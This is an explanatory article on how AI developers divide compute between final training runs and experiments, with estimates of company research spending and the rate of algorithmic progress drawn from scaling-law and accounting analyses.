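# How AI developers divide compute between large training runs and better algorithms, and what that does to the pace of progress

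## Training runs, algorithmic efficiency and effective compute

AI developers use computing power, or compute, both for large training runs, which produce new models, and for experiments to find ways to train later models better or more cheaply. A chip cannot do both at once, so every developer has to decide how to divide its hardware between them. According to *AI scaling*, a running account by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, compute and infrastructure cost the developer Anthropic almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023.

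### From small experiments to a released model

Few developers describe a whole training run in public. The K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence did so in *K2-Horizon* (2026), which follows six language models from the first tests to release. The largest has about 375 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. The team began work on it with small experiments. It fitted a rule for the learning rate (how much each training step changes the parameters) across several model sizes, and it chose the mix of training data by predicting how a full-sized model would score on tests. It made these choices early because the next stage takes most of the compute.

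In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a very large body of text. The team pre-trained the K2 flagship on 15.1 trillion tokens. It then used another 1.9 trillion, more carefully chosen, in a stage it calls mid-training, which also enabled the model to handle longer documents. Post-training then shaped the model for particular tasks. The team trained five separate versions, each in its own field, such as search or scientific reasoning, by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a checker rewards success. It merged the five into one model and finished with a round of training on demonstrations. All of the post-training took 13.3 days.

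A final training run produces a model that the developer releases, and it includes both pre-training and post-training. Research compute is all the computing power used to develop models, including final training runs. Experiment compute is the research compute used outside final training runs, which includes running experiments, training unreleased models and generating synthetic data.

### Counting a run in FLOP

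Developers usually measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic operations on a chip. The count does not depend on the hardware's price or speed, so people can use it to compare runs that took place years apart.

Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to its database of models, gives two ways to estimate training compute. The simpler one multiplies the parameters by the training tokens and then by six, because each token takes about two operations per parameter to produce a prediction and about four more to calculate the corrections. The K2 flagship uses only 23.6 billion of its parameters for each token, so this method puts its pre-training at about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The other method multiplies the number of chips, the running time, the peak speed of each chip and the utilization, which is the fraction of peak speed that the chips achieve, typically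 30 to 50% in large runs.

A small run shows how chip time, FLOP and money relate. *EngGPT2* (2026) puts pre-training for the language model of that name at roughly 235,000 hours on Nvidia A100 chips, at 21% of peak speed, which works out to about 5.5 × 10²² FLOP. The whole pipeline took about 250,000 chip-hours and cost around €500,000, at an assumed €2 an hour. Post-training used 4,000 of those hours but well under 1% of the FLOP, because generating the model's attempts token by token leaves much of a chip idle.

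A model's published FLOP count can also understate the compute used to develop it. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, treats the total number of operations as the main driver of capability, but it recommends that developers exclude versions and branches they later discard.

### Scaling laws and the measurement of capability

More compute gives a better model, with diminishing returns, and researchers call the relationship a scaling law. *Scaling Down the Scaling Laws* (2026) traces it to Kaplan and colleagues, who showed in 2020 that a language model's loss falls predictably as its size, data and compute grow. Loss measures how badly the model predicts text, so lower is better. In the simple form that *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives, the law is

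L(C) = L∞ + A × C^(−α)

where C is compute, L∞ is a floor that no amount of compute can get below, and A and α are positive constants. For language models α tends to be small. Take 0.05 as an illustration: doubling the compute removes about 3% of the loss above the floor, multiplying it by ten removes about 11%, and halving that loss takes roughly a million times as much compute. On logarithmic axes the fall is a straight line, but only over the range that someone has measured, and a change of method can change the slope.

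A developer can spend compute on a larger network or on more data. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, start from a version of the law that keeps the two apart:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens and E is the floor. The constants differ from those in the simpler formula. Compute is about 6 × N × D, so on a fixed budget a bigger model must train on less data. Past a certain model size, the second fraction grows faster than the first shrinks. The single-variable curve applies when a developer has balanced model size and data sensibly.

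Loss doesn't directly measure usefulness, so researchers measure capability with benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. Good models soon score near 100% on any one benchmark, after which their scores no longer show which is better. A capability index avoids this problem by combining many benchmarks. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses 41, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, and combines them with item response theory, a technique from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams. Each model gets a capability C, and each benchmark gets a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D))), according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, so a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how sharply scores rise around that point. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 13 ECI points on the puzzle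 benchmark ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML. A statistical procedure finds the values that best fit all the known scores, so two models tested on different benchmarks can be compared through other models tested on both. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A single number also hides specialization. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the index, found that Claude models did better than their overall capability predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images.

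The same paper found that capability, measured on its own earlier version of the scale, grows roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute. Each doubling of compute adds about the same amount of capability but requires twice as much additional compute as the previous doubling.

### Algorithmic efficiency and effective compute

Two developers with equal compute can end up with quite different models because one has better methods or better data. The difference is usually measured by comparing how much compute each needs to reach the same result. Ho and colleagues (2024) defined one algorithm as twice as good as another if it gets the same result with half the compute. Algorithmic efficiency is how little training compute a developer needs to reach a given capability, including savings from both data and methods. On a graph of capability against compute, a gain in algorithmic efficiency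 moves the curve to the left.

Effective compute is physical training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some reference date. The straight-line relationship between capability and the logarithm of training compute shows why the two are multiplied. If capability is k × ln(F) + b, where F is training compute and k and b are constants, then a method that is g times as efficient lets F operations achieve what used to take g × F operations. Capability becomes k × ln(g × F) + b, so doubling g has the same effect as doubling F.

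Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, made an early estimate of growth in effective compute at OpenAI. Between 2012 and 2018, the compute used in the largest AI experiments grew 300,000-fold, while the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, fell by a factor of 25. Multiplying the two gives a 7.5-million-fold rise in effective compute. This estimate applies a result about image recognition to the whole field, and Hernandez and Brown considered it the most speculative part of their paper. They also thought 25 was probably too low, because measuring the compute needed to repeat an old result misses the progress that first made the result possible.

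Using a single multiplier also means assuming that a gain is equally large at every scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) replaced the multiplier with a function f(C), where the new method needs only C/f(C) compute to match the old method's performance with compute C. If f is constant, the scaling curve moves left and keeps its slope. If f grows with C, the improvement is scale-dependent and is worth more to developers who can afford larger runs. They found both kinds of improvement in their experiments.

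*GATE* (2025), which presents an economic model of AI automation, raises a further difficulty: research may lower the cost of existing capabilities faster than it produces new ones, and effective compute combines both kinds of progress in one measure. For example, distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, can greatly reduce the cost of matching the larger model but does not give the developer a way to surpass it, according to an Epoch AI newsletter post. Effective compute is still workable for planning, and major AI labs use it that way, but an increase in it does not guarantee that a developer's best model will improve.

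### Three ways to double effective compute

Suppose a developer owns 20,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. It plans to use half of them for a 90-day training run and the other half for experiments. At 40% utilization, the run uses about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. It takes 21.6 million chip-hours, which cost about €43 million at €2 an hour. The developer then wants to double the effective compute.

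It could train for 180 days. This would use another 21.6 million chip-hours and delay the release by three months. Experiments would continue during the run, but most of their findings would come too late to be used in it, although the K2 Team did change its flagship's data mix almost halfway through pre-training. Meanwhile, other developers would move ahead. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the best models were gaining 0.55 units of capability a year on their scale. With their average value for k, 0.168, doubling compute adds about 0.12 units, which is about as much as the frontier gains in two and a half months. The estimate of k is uncertain because it rests on three generations of Meta's Llama models, so these figures show at most that the gain and the delay are of similar size.

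It could instead put all 20,000 chips on the run and finish in 90 days. The extra chip-hours are the same and the release date doesn't change, but experiments stop for three months unless the developer can rent more chips for about another €43 million. Doubling the chips also doesn't quite double the work done, because some training steps must happen in sequence and the chips lose time exchanging results. In practice, developers have both added chips and lengthened runs. Epoch AI broke down the growth of the largest training runs since 2018 and found that the number of chips rose about 1.7-fold a year and the length of runs about 1.5-fold, with faster chips accounting for most of the rest.

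A large training run puts more compute at risk if training goes wrong. The K2 Team had to return its flagship model to an earlier saved copy 40 times during pre-training, mostly after sudden jumps in the loss. At one point it restarted more than forty times from the same place before a deeper rollback allowed training to continue. The deepest rollback discarded only about 1% of the planned steps. Model size doesn't fully explain the rollbacks, since the team's 7-billion-parameter model needed 43 and its 32-billion-parameter model needed 13.

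The developer could instead keep 10,000 chips on experiments until they yield a method that halves the compute needed. The planned 90-day run would then match one twice as large, or reach its original target in 45 days. Unlike extra chip-hours, the method also helps every later run. OpenAI has pointed out that efficiency gains let researchers do more experiments with the same time and money. This feedback is also part of arguments about a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI software at an accelerating rate without more chips.

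The developer cannot know beforehand how much time or compute the search for a better algorithm will take. It might take two weeks, or it might use more chip-hours than the longer run would have and find nothing. Small experiments can also mislead. When the K2 Team tested a smaller batch size (the amount of data in each training step) on three small models, the loss on training data fell by 3 to 5%. On data held back for checking, the loss fell by about 1% for one model and 0.4% for another, and rose very slightly for the third. The team adopted a smaller batch anyway. Epoch AI cites remarks by Alex Paino, who helped pre-train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, that many innovations look good at small scale and fail at large scale. A developer can guard against this by testing at larger scale, but such tests need a great deal of compute and use the same chips as the training run.

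## How AI companies divide their research compute

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, with only 9.6% going to final training runs and the rest to experiments. Developers rarely publish how they divide their compute, so the estimate is based on press reports and assumptions about individual models. Two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, have since disclosed their spending on research compute, and both spent less than half of it on final training runs.

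### OpenAI in 2024

The spending figures come from documents that OpenAI shared with investors in September 2024 and that journalists later saw. The documents, which used projections for the last quarter of 2024, show $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for inference (running finished models for customers) and $1 billion for research compute. The research figure was only the part of a larger cost that OpenAI assigned to 2024. Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI was spreading this cost over two years, which makes the full amount $2 billion. It then added training and research together, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company separates the two. Other accounting assumptions wouldn't change the result much. Spreading the cost over three years would lower the share of final training runs to about 8%, and counting only the $1 billion would raise it to about 12%.

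Epoch AI had to estimate the cost of the final training runs itself. It looked at models that OpenAI released or announced up to the end of March 2025, to allow for the delay between training a model and releasing it. The largest was GPT-4.5. Epoch AI assumed that its training took 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips and 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Using the geometric mean of each range gives about 185 million chip-hours at a cost of $390 million, about four fifths of the estimated total cost of all final runs. GPT-4o took perhaps 1 to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would cost tens of millions of dollars. Epoch AI assumed that training the reasoning models OpenAI built on top of GPT-4o and its smaller version took only 1 to 30% of the compute used for the original models.

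The 9.6% therefore depends mostly on one training run, GPT-4.5's, which OpenAI has never described in detail. That run would have cost $130 million using the lowest value in every range and nearly $1.2 billion using the highest. Even at the highest figure, final training runs would account for about a quarter of research compute.

### MiniMax and Z.ai

MiniMax and Z.ai both listed on the Hong Kong Stock Exchange in January 2026 and had to publish detailed accounts. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared those accounts with the models the companies had released. They estimated that final training runs took 22.6% of MiniMax's $141 million of research compute and 12.3% of Z.ai's $216 million.

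The accounts give total spending but not the cost of each model. For most models Denain and Wu started from an estimate of the FLOP used in training, and converted it into dollars:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

The part in brackets is the number of operations that one chip completes in an hour, so dividing by it gives chip-hours. Denain and Wu assumed that the companies used Nvidia's H800 chip, with a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. They used a higher speed for MiniMax-M2, which MiniMax trained with less precise arithmetic. At 25% utilization and $2 an hour, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 1.1 million chip-hours and costs about $2.2 million.

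Denain and Wu did not know the true utilization or price, so they assumed 15 to 35% utilization for pre-training and for fine-tuning on demonstrations, and a price of $1.50 to $3. Across those ranges, the same run could cost from $1.2 million to $5.6 million. Reinforcement learning costs more per operation because it leaves more of each chip idle. They put its utilization at 5 to 20% in their main text but at 1 to 10% in their appendix. The lower range would roughly triple the estimated cost of reinforcement learning, which matters for any model that had a lot of it.

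To see how much these uncertainties could change the result, Denain and Wu ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with randomly chosen inputs. In each of 50,000 repetitions, they drew one utilization and one price for all models, plus a FLOP count for each model with too little public information. The spread of the results gave them an interval. If chips cost more than expected in 2025, they probably did so for every model a company trained, so drawing a separate price for each model would have let the errors cancel out and made the intervals too narrow.

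A company pays for a model's development months before releasing it, so Denain and Wu also assumed a delay of one quarter between spending and release. For MiniMax, they compared spending from October 2024 to September 2025 with the models it released during 2025. For Z.ai, they compared spending from July 2024 to June 2025 with the models it released from October 2024 to September 2025.

This assumption matters a lot when spending is growing fast. A separate breakdown by Epoch AI puts Z.ai's research compute at $183 million in the first half of 2025, which leaves only about $33 million of the $216 million total for the half-year before. With a delay of two quarters, roughly half of the $183 million would be excluded from the comparison, and Z.ai's share would rise to around 20%. However, the $216 million covers only fees paid to outside compute providers, not the hardware that Z.ai owns,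 so the true total is higher and the share lower.

MiniMax's total is also in doubt. The same breakdown gives $142 million for the first nine months of 2025, slightly more than Denain and Wu give for twelve months. If the nine-month figure is right, the full year must have cost more than their estimate, and the 22.6% is too high.

MiniMax's share also depends heavily on Hailuo 02, a model that generates video. MiniMax did not disclose enough to determine the model's training compute precisely, and Denain and Wu's 90% interval for the cost is $5 million to $51 million, with a median of $18 million. They considered this reasonable because Hailuo brought in 32.7% of MiniMax's revenue in 2025, and companies tend to spend more on training models that matter commercially. That is fairly thin evidence for the largest item in the estimate. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2%,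 with an interval of 6.4% to 23.5%. This figure is too low for the rest of the company, because it excludes Hailuo's final runs but still counts its experiments in the research total. If Hailuo also used about a third of the research compute, the share for everything else would be about 18%.

### What the other spending pays for

OpenAI spent $4.5 billion outside final training runs, enough to pay for eleven more runs the size of GPT-4.5 at the prices Epoch AI assumed. No company has published a breakdown of this kind of spending, but its main uses are known.

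In scaling experiments, developers train a series of small models to predict how a method will perform in a large one, as the K2 Team did when it set its learning rate. Each model may take little compute, but a developer has to repeat the series for every method it seriously considers. Before a large run, developers also do fairly large trial runs, often called derisking runs, to check that the methods work together. They also use compute to generate synthetic data, which is training material that existing models write, and this can require running those models on a vast number of prompts. Developers also train some models that they never release, and do basic research that may not lead to any particular model.

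The boundary depends partly on bookkeeping, since the same chip-hours change category if the developer decides a model isn't good enough to release. Denain and Wu also left out models that companies served directly to customers without releasing them publicly, although they doubted this made much difference.

### Dollars and FLOP

Final training runs usually make up a larger share of a developer's FLOP than of its compute spending. Engineers work hard to keep every chip busy during a final run, but chips set aside for experiments sit idle between runs, when jobs fail, and while researchers look for bugs. A dollar spent on experiments therefore usually buys fewer operations.

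If both activities use the same chips at the same price, the conversion is

f = s × u₁ ÷ (s × u₁ + (1 − s) × u₂)

where s is the share of dollars that goes to final training runs, f is their share of FLOP, u₁ is their utilization and u₂ is the utilization in everything else. Suppose final runs take 10% of the money and reach 35% utilization. If the other work reaches 25%, final runs account for about 13% of the FLOP. If it reaches only 15%, they account for about 21%. Long reinforcement learning in the final run would reduce the difference.

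Measuring GPT-4.5's share of research compute in chip time gives a rough check that doesn't depend on rental prices for the run. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's chips at the equivalent of 103,000 H100s at the end of 2023 and 386,000 a year later. Assuming steady exponential growth, the average over 2024 was about 214,000. Research took roughly 74% of the year's compute spending, so if chip time was divided the same way, research had about 57 million chip-days. The middle estimate for GPT-4.5 is 7.7 million chip-days, or 13% of that, compared with 8% in dollars. The low and high estimates give 6% and 29%. The share is higher in chip time because OpenAI's total compute bill works out to more than $3.50 per chip-hour, while Epoch AI priced the GPT-4.5 run at $1.50 to $3. The 9.6% estimate may therefore be somewhat low, but the error would have to be much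 larger for final training runs to be the main use of research compute.

### The costs of followers

If developers spend most of their research compute finding out what works, a company that learns the answer from someone else should be able to build a similar model with much less compute. It can read the leading developers' papers, hear rumors, study how their models behave or train on those models' output. Just knowing that something is possible can sometimes help. Denain and Wu reasoned that such a company should need fewer experiments and so put a larger share of its research compute into final training runs.

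MiniMax seems to fit, since its share is more than twice OpenAI's and Anthropic has disclosed that MiniMax extracted over 13 million exchanges from its Claude models for distillation. Z.ai doesn't fit, because its 12.3% share is close to OpenAI's. Denain and Wu considered three companies too few to decide the matter. Accounting for Hailuo also makes MiniMax's lead less impressive, and the uncertainty about Z.ai's timing is as large as the difference between the two companies.

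The share of spending that goes to final training runs is a poor test of savings from copying, because copying can make those runs cheaper too. For example, a leader might spend $10 million on a final run and $90 million on experiments. If a follower needs only a third of the experiments, it spends $30 million on them and $10 million on the final run, whose share rises from 10% to 25%. But if the leader's methods or its models' output also halve the cost of the follower's final run to $5 million, that share is only 14%, even though the follower has saved more money. Z.ai's figure is therefore compatible with either large savings from copying or none.

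OpenAI's research compute in 2024 cost 23 times Z.ai's total and 35 times MiniMax's, but OpenAI was developing more capable models, so the gap doesn't show how much Z.ai and MiniMax saved by learning from others. A better test would compare what companies spent to reach the same score on a capability index.

### Research and customers in 2025 and 2026

Research also competes with customers for chips. Epoch AI's figures, which come from press reports for OpenAI and Anthropic and from listing documents for the two Chinese companies, give the following division:

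| Company and period | Research compute | Inference for customers | Research share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about $8 billion | about $8 billion | about 50% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| MiniMax, January–September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
| Z.ai, January–June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

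The OpenAI figures for 2025 apply a roughly even split to the $16 billion cloud bill that Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites from media reports, which puts research spending at about $8 billion. OpenAI's research share fell, but its research spending rose by about 60%. The figures OpenAI gave investors don't show how much of the $8 billion went to final training runs. There is no sign that the share grew much, since Epoch AI judged that GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship model of 2025, took less training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI also had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and half of them would be almost fourteen times the size of the cluster in the middle estimate for GPT-4.5.

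OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 don't settle how the company divides its research compute. *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that the company spent $34 billion against revenue of $13 billion. About $19 billion of the spending was on research and development, according to *上市前夕“负重”狂奔！OpenAI去年支出高达340亿美元* (2026), a report on the same accounts by the Chinese news agency 财联社. That is more than OpenAI's whole reported cloud bill, so it must include a good deal besides compute.

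Anthropic's prospectus gives a much better view of total spending. Compute and infrastructure cost the company $18.8 billion in the first nine months of 2026, up from $4.4 billion in the same months of 2025, according to the market research firm Sacra's *Anthropic*. These figures combine research with serving customers, so they can't be used to check how Epoch AI divided spending between the two. They can be used to check Epoch AI's total for 2025, $6.8 billion, which came from projections that Anthropic itself considered optimistic. Subtracting the 2025 nine-month figure from that total leaves $2.4 billion for the last quarter, which is plausible because the company spent about $2.0 billion in the quarter before and $3.4 billion in the quarter after.

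The accounts also give a rough minimum for research's share of compute in early 2025. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter analysis of the prospectus, calculated that Anthropic spent $2.51 on compute for every dollar of revenue in the first quarter of that year. Unless the compute used to serve customers cost more than the revenue it brought in, at least 60% of compute spending went to other uses. By the second quarter of 2026, compute spending had fallen to 48 cents per dollar of revenue, which is too low for the same reasoning to give a minimum.

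Knowing Anthropic's margin on serving customers would help outsiders estimate how much of its compute spending goes to research. Palazzolo gives one possible figure in *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*. If 85% of revenue remained after Anthropic paid to serve its customers in the second quarter of 2026, serving took about $1.7 billion of the $5.6 billion spent on compute, and about 70% was left for research. Other definitions of the margin would give a different split. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* that Anthropic does not report how many tokens it processes for customers, what each costs, or how much of its contracted capacity is in use. With those numbers, outsiders could estimate the cost of serving customers and subtract it from total compute spending.

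Even a good estimate of research compute would leave the cost of final training runs unknown, and company accounts are becoming harder to use as companies change how they obtain chips. Epoch AI's method works best when a developer rents its chips, because the bill for a period then roughly matches the computing it did. SpaceX, which now includes the AI developer xAI, owns training clusters and presents this as an advantage in its listing documents. An owner pays for chips up front and spreads the cost over years. It may also rent some of them out, and The Decoder reported from the filing that Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for compute. Anthropic is also taking on $161 billion in five-year equipment leases, according to Strauss and O'Reilly, and will spread their cost over time much as if it had bought the machines. Its compute expense in a given quarter will then depend partly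 on accounting schedules, and less on how many experiments and training runs it carried out.

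## How fast algorithms improve, and how much of the gain depends on scale

Much of the compute that developers use outside final training runs goes to the search for better methods and data. Estimates of the resulting gains vary widely. By most estimates, the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls about threefold a year or faster, and by some, it falls tenfold or more. Part of the measured gain may come from larger training runs, though, because some improvements help more at larger scales.

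### Two ways to estimate the rate

The simplest way to measure algorithmic progress is to pick a level of capability and track how much training compute models need to reach it. If one model needs 10²⁴ FLOP and a model released two years later needs 10²³, the compute required has fallen tenfold in two years, or about 3.2-fold a year. Hernandez and Brown used this method to measure progress since AlexNet. It requires few assumptions about how compute and capability are related, but only a handful of models reach any given level, so one unusual pair can distort the result. Epoch AI gives the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. That pair alone would imply a fivefold gain per month, which compounds to about 240-million-fold per year.

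The rate of improvement also depends on the accuracy target. According to *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), the compute needed to classify 60% of a standard set of images correctly halved every 7.7 months. For 80% accuracy it halved every 6.7 months, and for 88% every 0.67 months, or about 20 days.

The other method is to fit a statistical model of compute, capability and time to many AI systems at once. Ho and colleagues did this in 2024 for language models. They took the scaling law that separates parameters N from training tokens D, and added a quality factor to each:

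L = E + A/(q_N × N)^α + B/(q_D × D)^β

They assumed that q_N and q_D grow exponentially with the calendar year, and looked for the growth rates that best fit the published results. Since training compute is about 6 × N × D, the two growth rates add up to the growth rate of effective compute due to better algorithms. They estimated that better algorithms doubled effective compute every 8.4 months, which is about 2.7-fold growth a year. The 95% interval for the doubling time was 4.5 to 14.3 months, or 6.3-fold to 1.8-fold growth a year. This method uses far more models, but it gives a wrong answer if the assumed equation is wrong.

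Epoch AI collected the main estimates in 2026. They include estimates from the two studies by Ho and colleagues and from 2025 studies by Scher and by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker. All of these estimates mostly reflect pre-training.

| Study | Method | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Statistical model | 3× | 1.5× to 64× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Statistical model | 6× | 2× to 50× |
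| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Fixed capability | 10× | 2× to 400× |
| Scher, 2025 | Fixed capability | 20× | 2× to 200× |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | Statistical model | 3× | 2× to 40× |

The 2024 study's range is wider here than in the original paper because Epoch AI used updated data. The ranges are wide mainly because good data is scarce. Developers often don't publish their training compute, and benchmarks stop being useful too quickly to show long trends. There is even less public data on post-training, the source of many recent improvements.

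In February 2026, Anson Ho, who led both of those studies, gave Epoch AI a new best guess of about 10-fold a year once post-training is included, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50. This is his personal judgment, not the output of a model. A simple comparison implies a lower gain of 2 to 5 times a year, because OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does much better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

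### Differences between developers

Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objected that the 2024 model treats every developer as having equally good algorithms in any given year. Some clearly have better ones, and a developer's algorithms probably affect how much compute it chooses to use. To see why this matters, leave out the floor E and the term for parameters, and take logarithms:

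ln L = ln B − β ln D − b(Y − Y₀) − βε

Here Y is the year, b measures how fast loss falls with time, and ε is how far a developer's algorithms are ahead of the average for that year. The rate of algorithmic progress is b/β. Researchers can't observe ε, so they fit the equation without it. If developers with better algorithms also use more data, researchers will attribute gains from the algorithms to the data, making their estimate of β too high and their estimated rate of progress too low. If developers with better algorithms use less data, perhaps because they can lead the market without it, the error goes the other way.

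Whitfill checked the size of the effect with simulated data in which the true rate was 45% a year. The standard method estimated 16.5% when the correlation between ε and the logarithm of dataset size was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. These estimates depend on Whitfill's assumption about how much developers differ.

Some evidence suggests that the real estimates are too high. Experiments that keep the algorithm fixed put β at about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues got about 0.04 from their historical data. If the experimental value is right, dividing by the smaller one overstates the exponential growth rate about ninefold, and a threefold gain each year would become a gain of about 13%. Whitfill called this a first pass because the two values of β could differ for many other reasons, and Ho and colleagues attributed the difference to the scale of the models in their data. A correction this large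 is also hard to reconcile with direct comparisons such as the one between gpt-oss-20b and GPT-3. Still, the objection shows that fitting the same kind of historical data again won't settle the matter, and Whitfill recommended experiments.

### Experiments with old and new designs

Gundlach and colleagues ran such experiments by training old and new kinds of language model on the same data. The older kind was the LSTM, a network that processes text one token at a time and carries a memory forward. The newer was the Transformer, introduced in 2017, which compares all the tokens in a passage with each other and is the basis of today's language models. They also trained a "retro" Transformer without four later refinements. The models were tiny, with about 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, and the final experiments took three days on eight Nvidia V100 chips.

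Most of the refinements made little difference. Gundlach and colleagues removed them one at a time from a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. A newer activation function saved 17%, and a newer way of encoding word order saved 44%. Changing the learning-rate schedule made less than 5% difference. Multiplying the separate gains for all four refinements predicts a 3.4-fold improvement, but restoring all four to the retro Transformer gave only a 1.3-fold improvement. The parts of each design work best together, so removing one from a modern model hurts it more than adding that part to the retro model helps.

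The gap between the LSTM and the Transformer was larger, and it grew with compute. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at about 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at about 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. Extending the fitted lines to 2 × 10²³ FLOP, and adding estimates from other research, gives a total gain over the LSTM of 21,400-fold. The change from LSTMs to early Transformers contributes a factor of 846, and correcting the balance between model size and data contributes a further factor of nearly 10. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended putting most additional compute into larger models. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues showed, in work usually known as Chinchilla, that developers should increase parameters and data in equal proportion. These two changes make up 91% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale, and the size of both gains depends on the scale of compute.

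The measured rate of progress therefore depends on which algorithm is used as the baseline. If developers adopted the Transformer and then made it larger every year without improving it, each new model would look more efficient than the last when compared with an LSTM of the same size. Gundlach and colleagues calculated that this measured gain would grow by 63% a year, even though there would be no progress relative to an ordinary Transformer.

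Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses the same results to estimate how much algorithmic efficiency would have improved if compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. From 2017 to 2025, it would have risen 155-fold instead of 21,400-fold, doubling every 13 months instead of every 7. Nearly all of the 155-fold gain would still have come from replacing the LSTM.

### How far the extrapolation can be trusted

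The experiments show fairly clearly that the Transformer's advantage grows with scale, but they are much weaker evidence of how large that advantage is in a modern training run. The LSTM experiments stopped below 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the 2025 figure extrapolates to runs about two million times as large. Even those runs are much smaller than the largest ones. Gundlach and colleagues based their 2025 frontier on the trend among notable models, and training GPT-4o probably took 50 to 250 times as much compute.

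Small differences in the slopes have a large effect over such a wide range of compute. In the paper's appendix, the loss above the floor falls as C^(−0.067) for the LSTM and C^(−0.093) for the Transformer. To match an LSTM trained with compute C, a Transformer therefore needs compute proportional to about C^0.72 (the exponent is 0.067/0.093). Its advantage grows as C^0.28, or 1.9-fold for every tenfold increase in compute. The two measured gains, 6.3-fold and 26-fold, imply a faster rise of about 2.6-fold for every tenfold increase. Starting from a 26-fold advantage at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, the slower rate gives roughly 2,000-fold at 2 × 10²³ FLOP and the faster rate gives roughly 18,000-fold.

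Gundlach and colleagues made a similar check for the compute budgets of 2023. They estimate a total gain by then of 6,930-fold in the main text and 3,360-fold in the appendix, where they use a revised fit. When they changed the difference between the two slopes by 25% in either direction, holding the loss measured at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The two scale-dependent changes made up most of the gain in every case.

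The LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage, because researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and very little time on scaling LSTMs. Better settings might narrow the gap. But the paper may understate scale dependence elsewhere, because it counts mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, as a constant twofold gain. Forethought cites two studies in which that gain grows with compute. The estimated gain is 7-fold at 10²² FLOP in one study and 20-fold at 10²⁰ FLOP in the other.

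Past algorithmic gains may have depended on scale partly because of what researchers were looking for. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Better algorithms then help only while A is less than T, so if compute stops growing, progress stops once A reaches T. But the paper also points out that developers who expected more compute every year had good reason to look for methods that work well with a lot of it. If their compute had been fixed, they might have found more methods that improve small runs.

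### Better data

Some researchers, including Beren Millidge in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), think better data accounts for most of the gain in algorithmic efficiency. Alibaba's Qwen3 has almost the same architecture and training setup as Meta's older Llama 2 but performs far better, which Millidge attributed almost entirely to its training data. Llama 2's data was mostly ordinary web pages, while Qwen3's included large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and exam-style questions. Developers also spend heavily on data. Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply it, each had revenue of about $1 billion.

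If this is right, some of the measured progress is narrower than it looks, because developers choose data that resembles the tests. Millidge offered little quantitative evidence but proposed training old and new model designs on old and new data, with the same compute, to see which change matters more.

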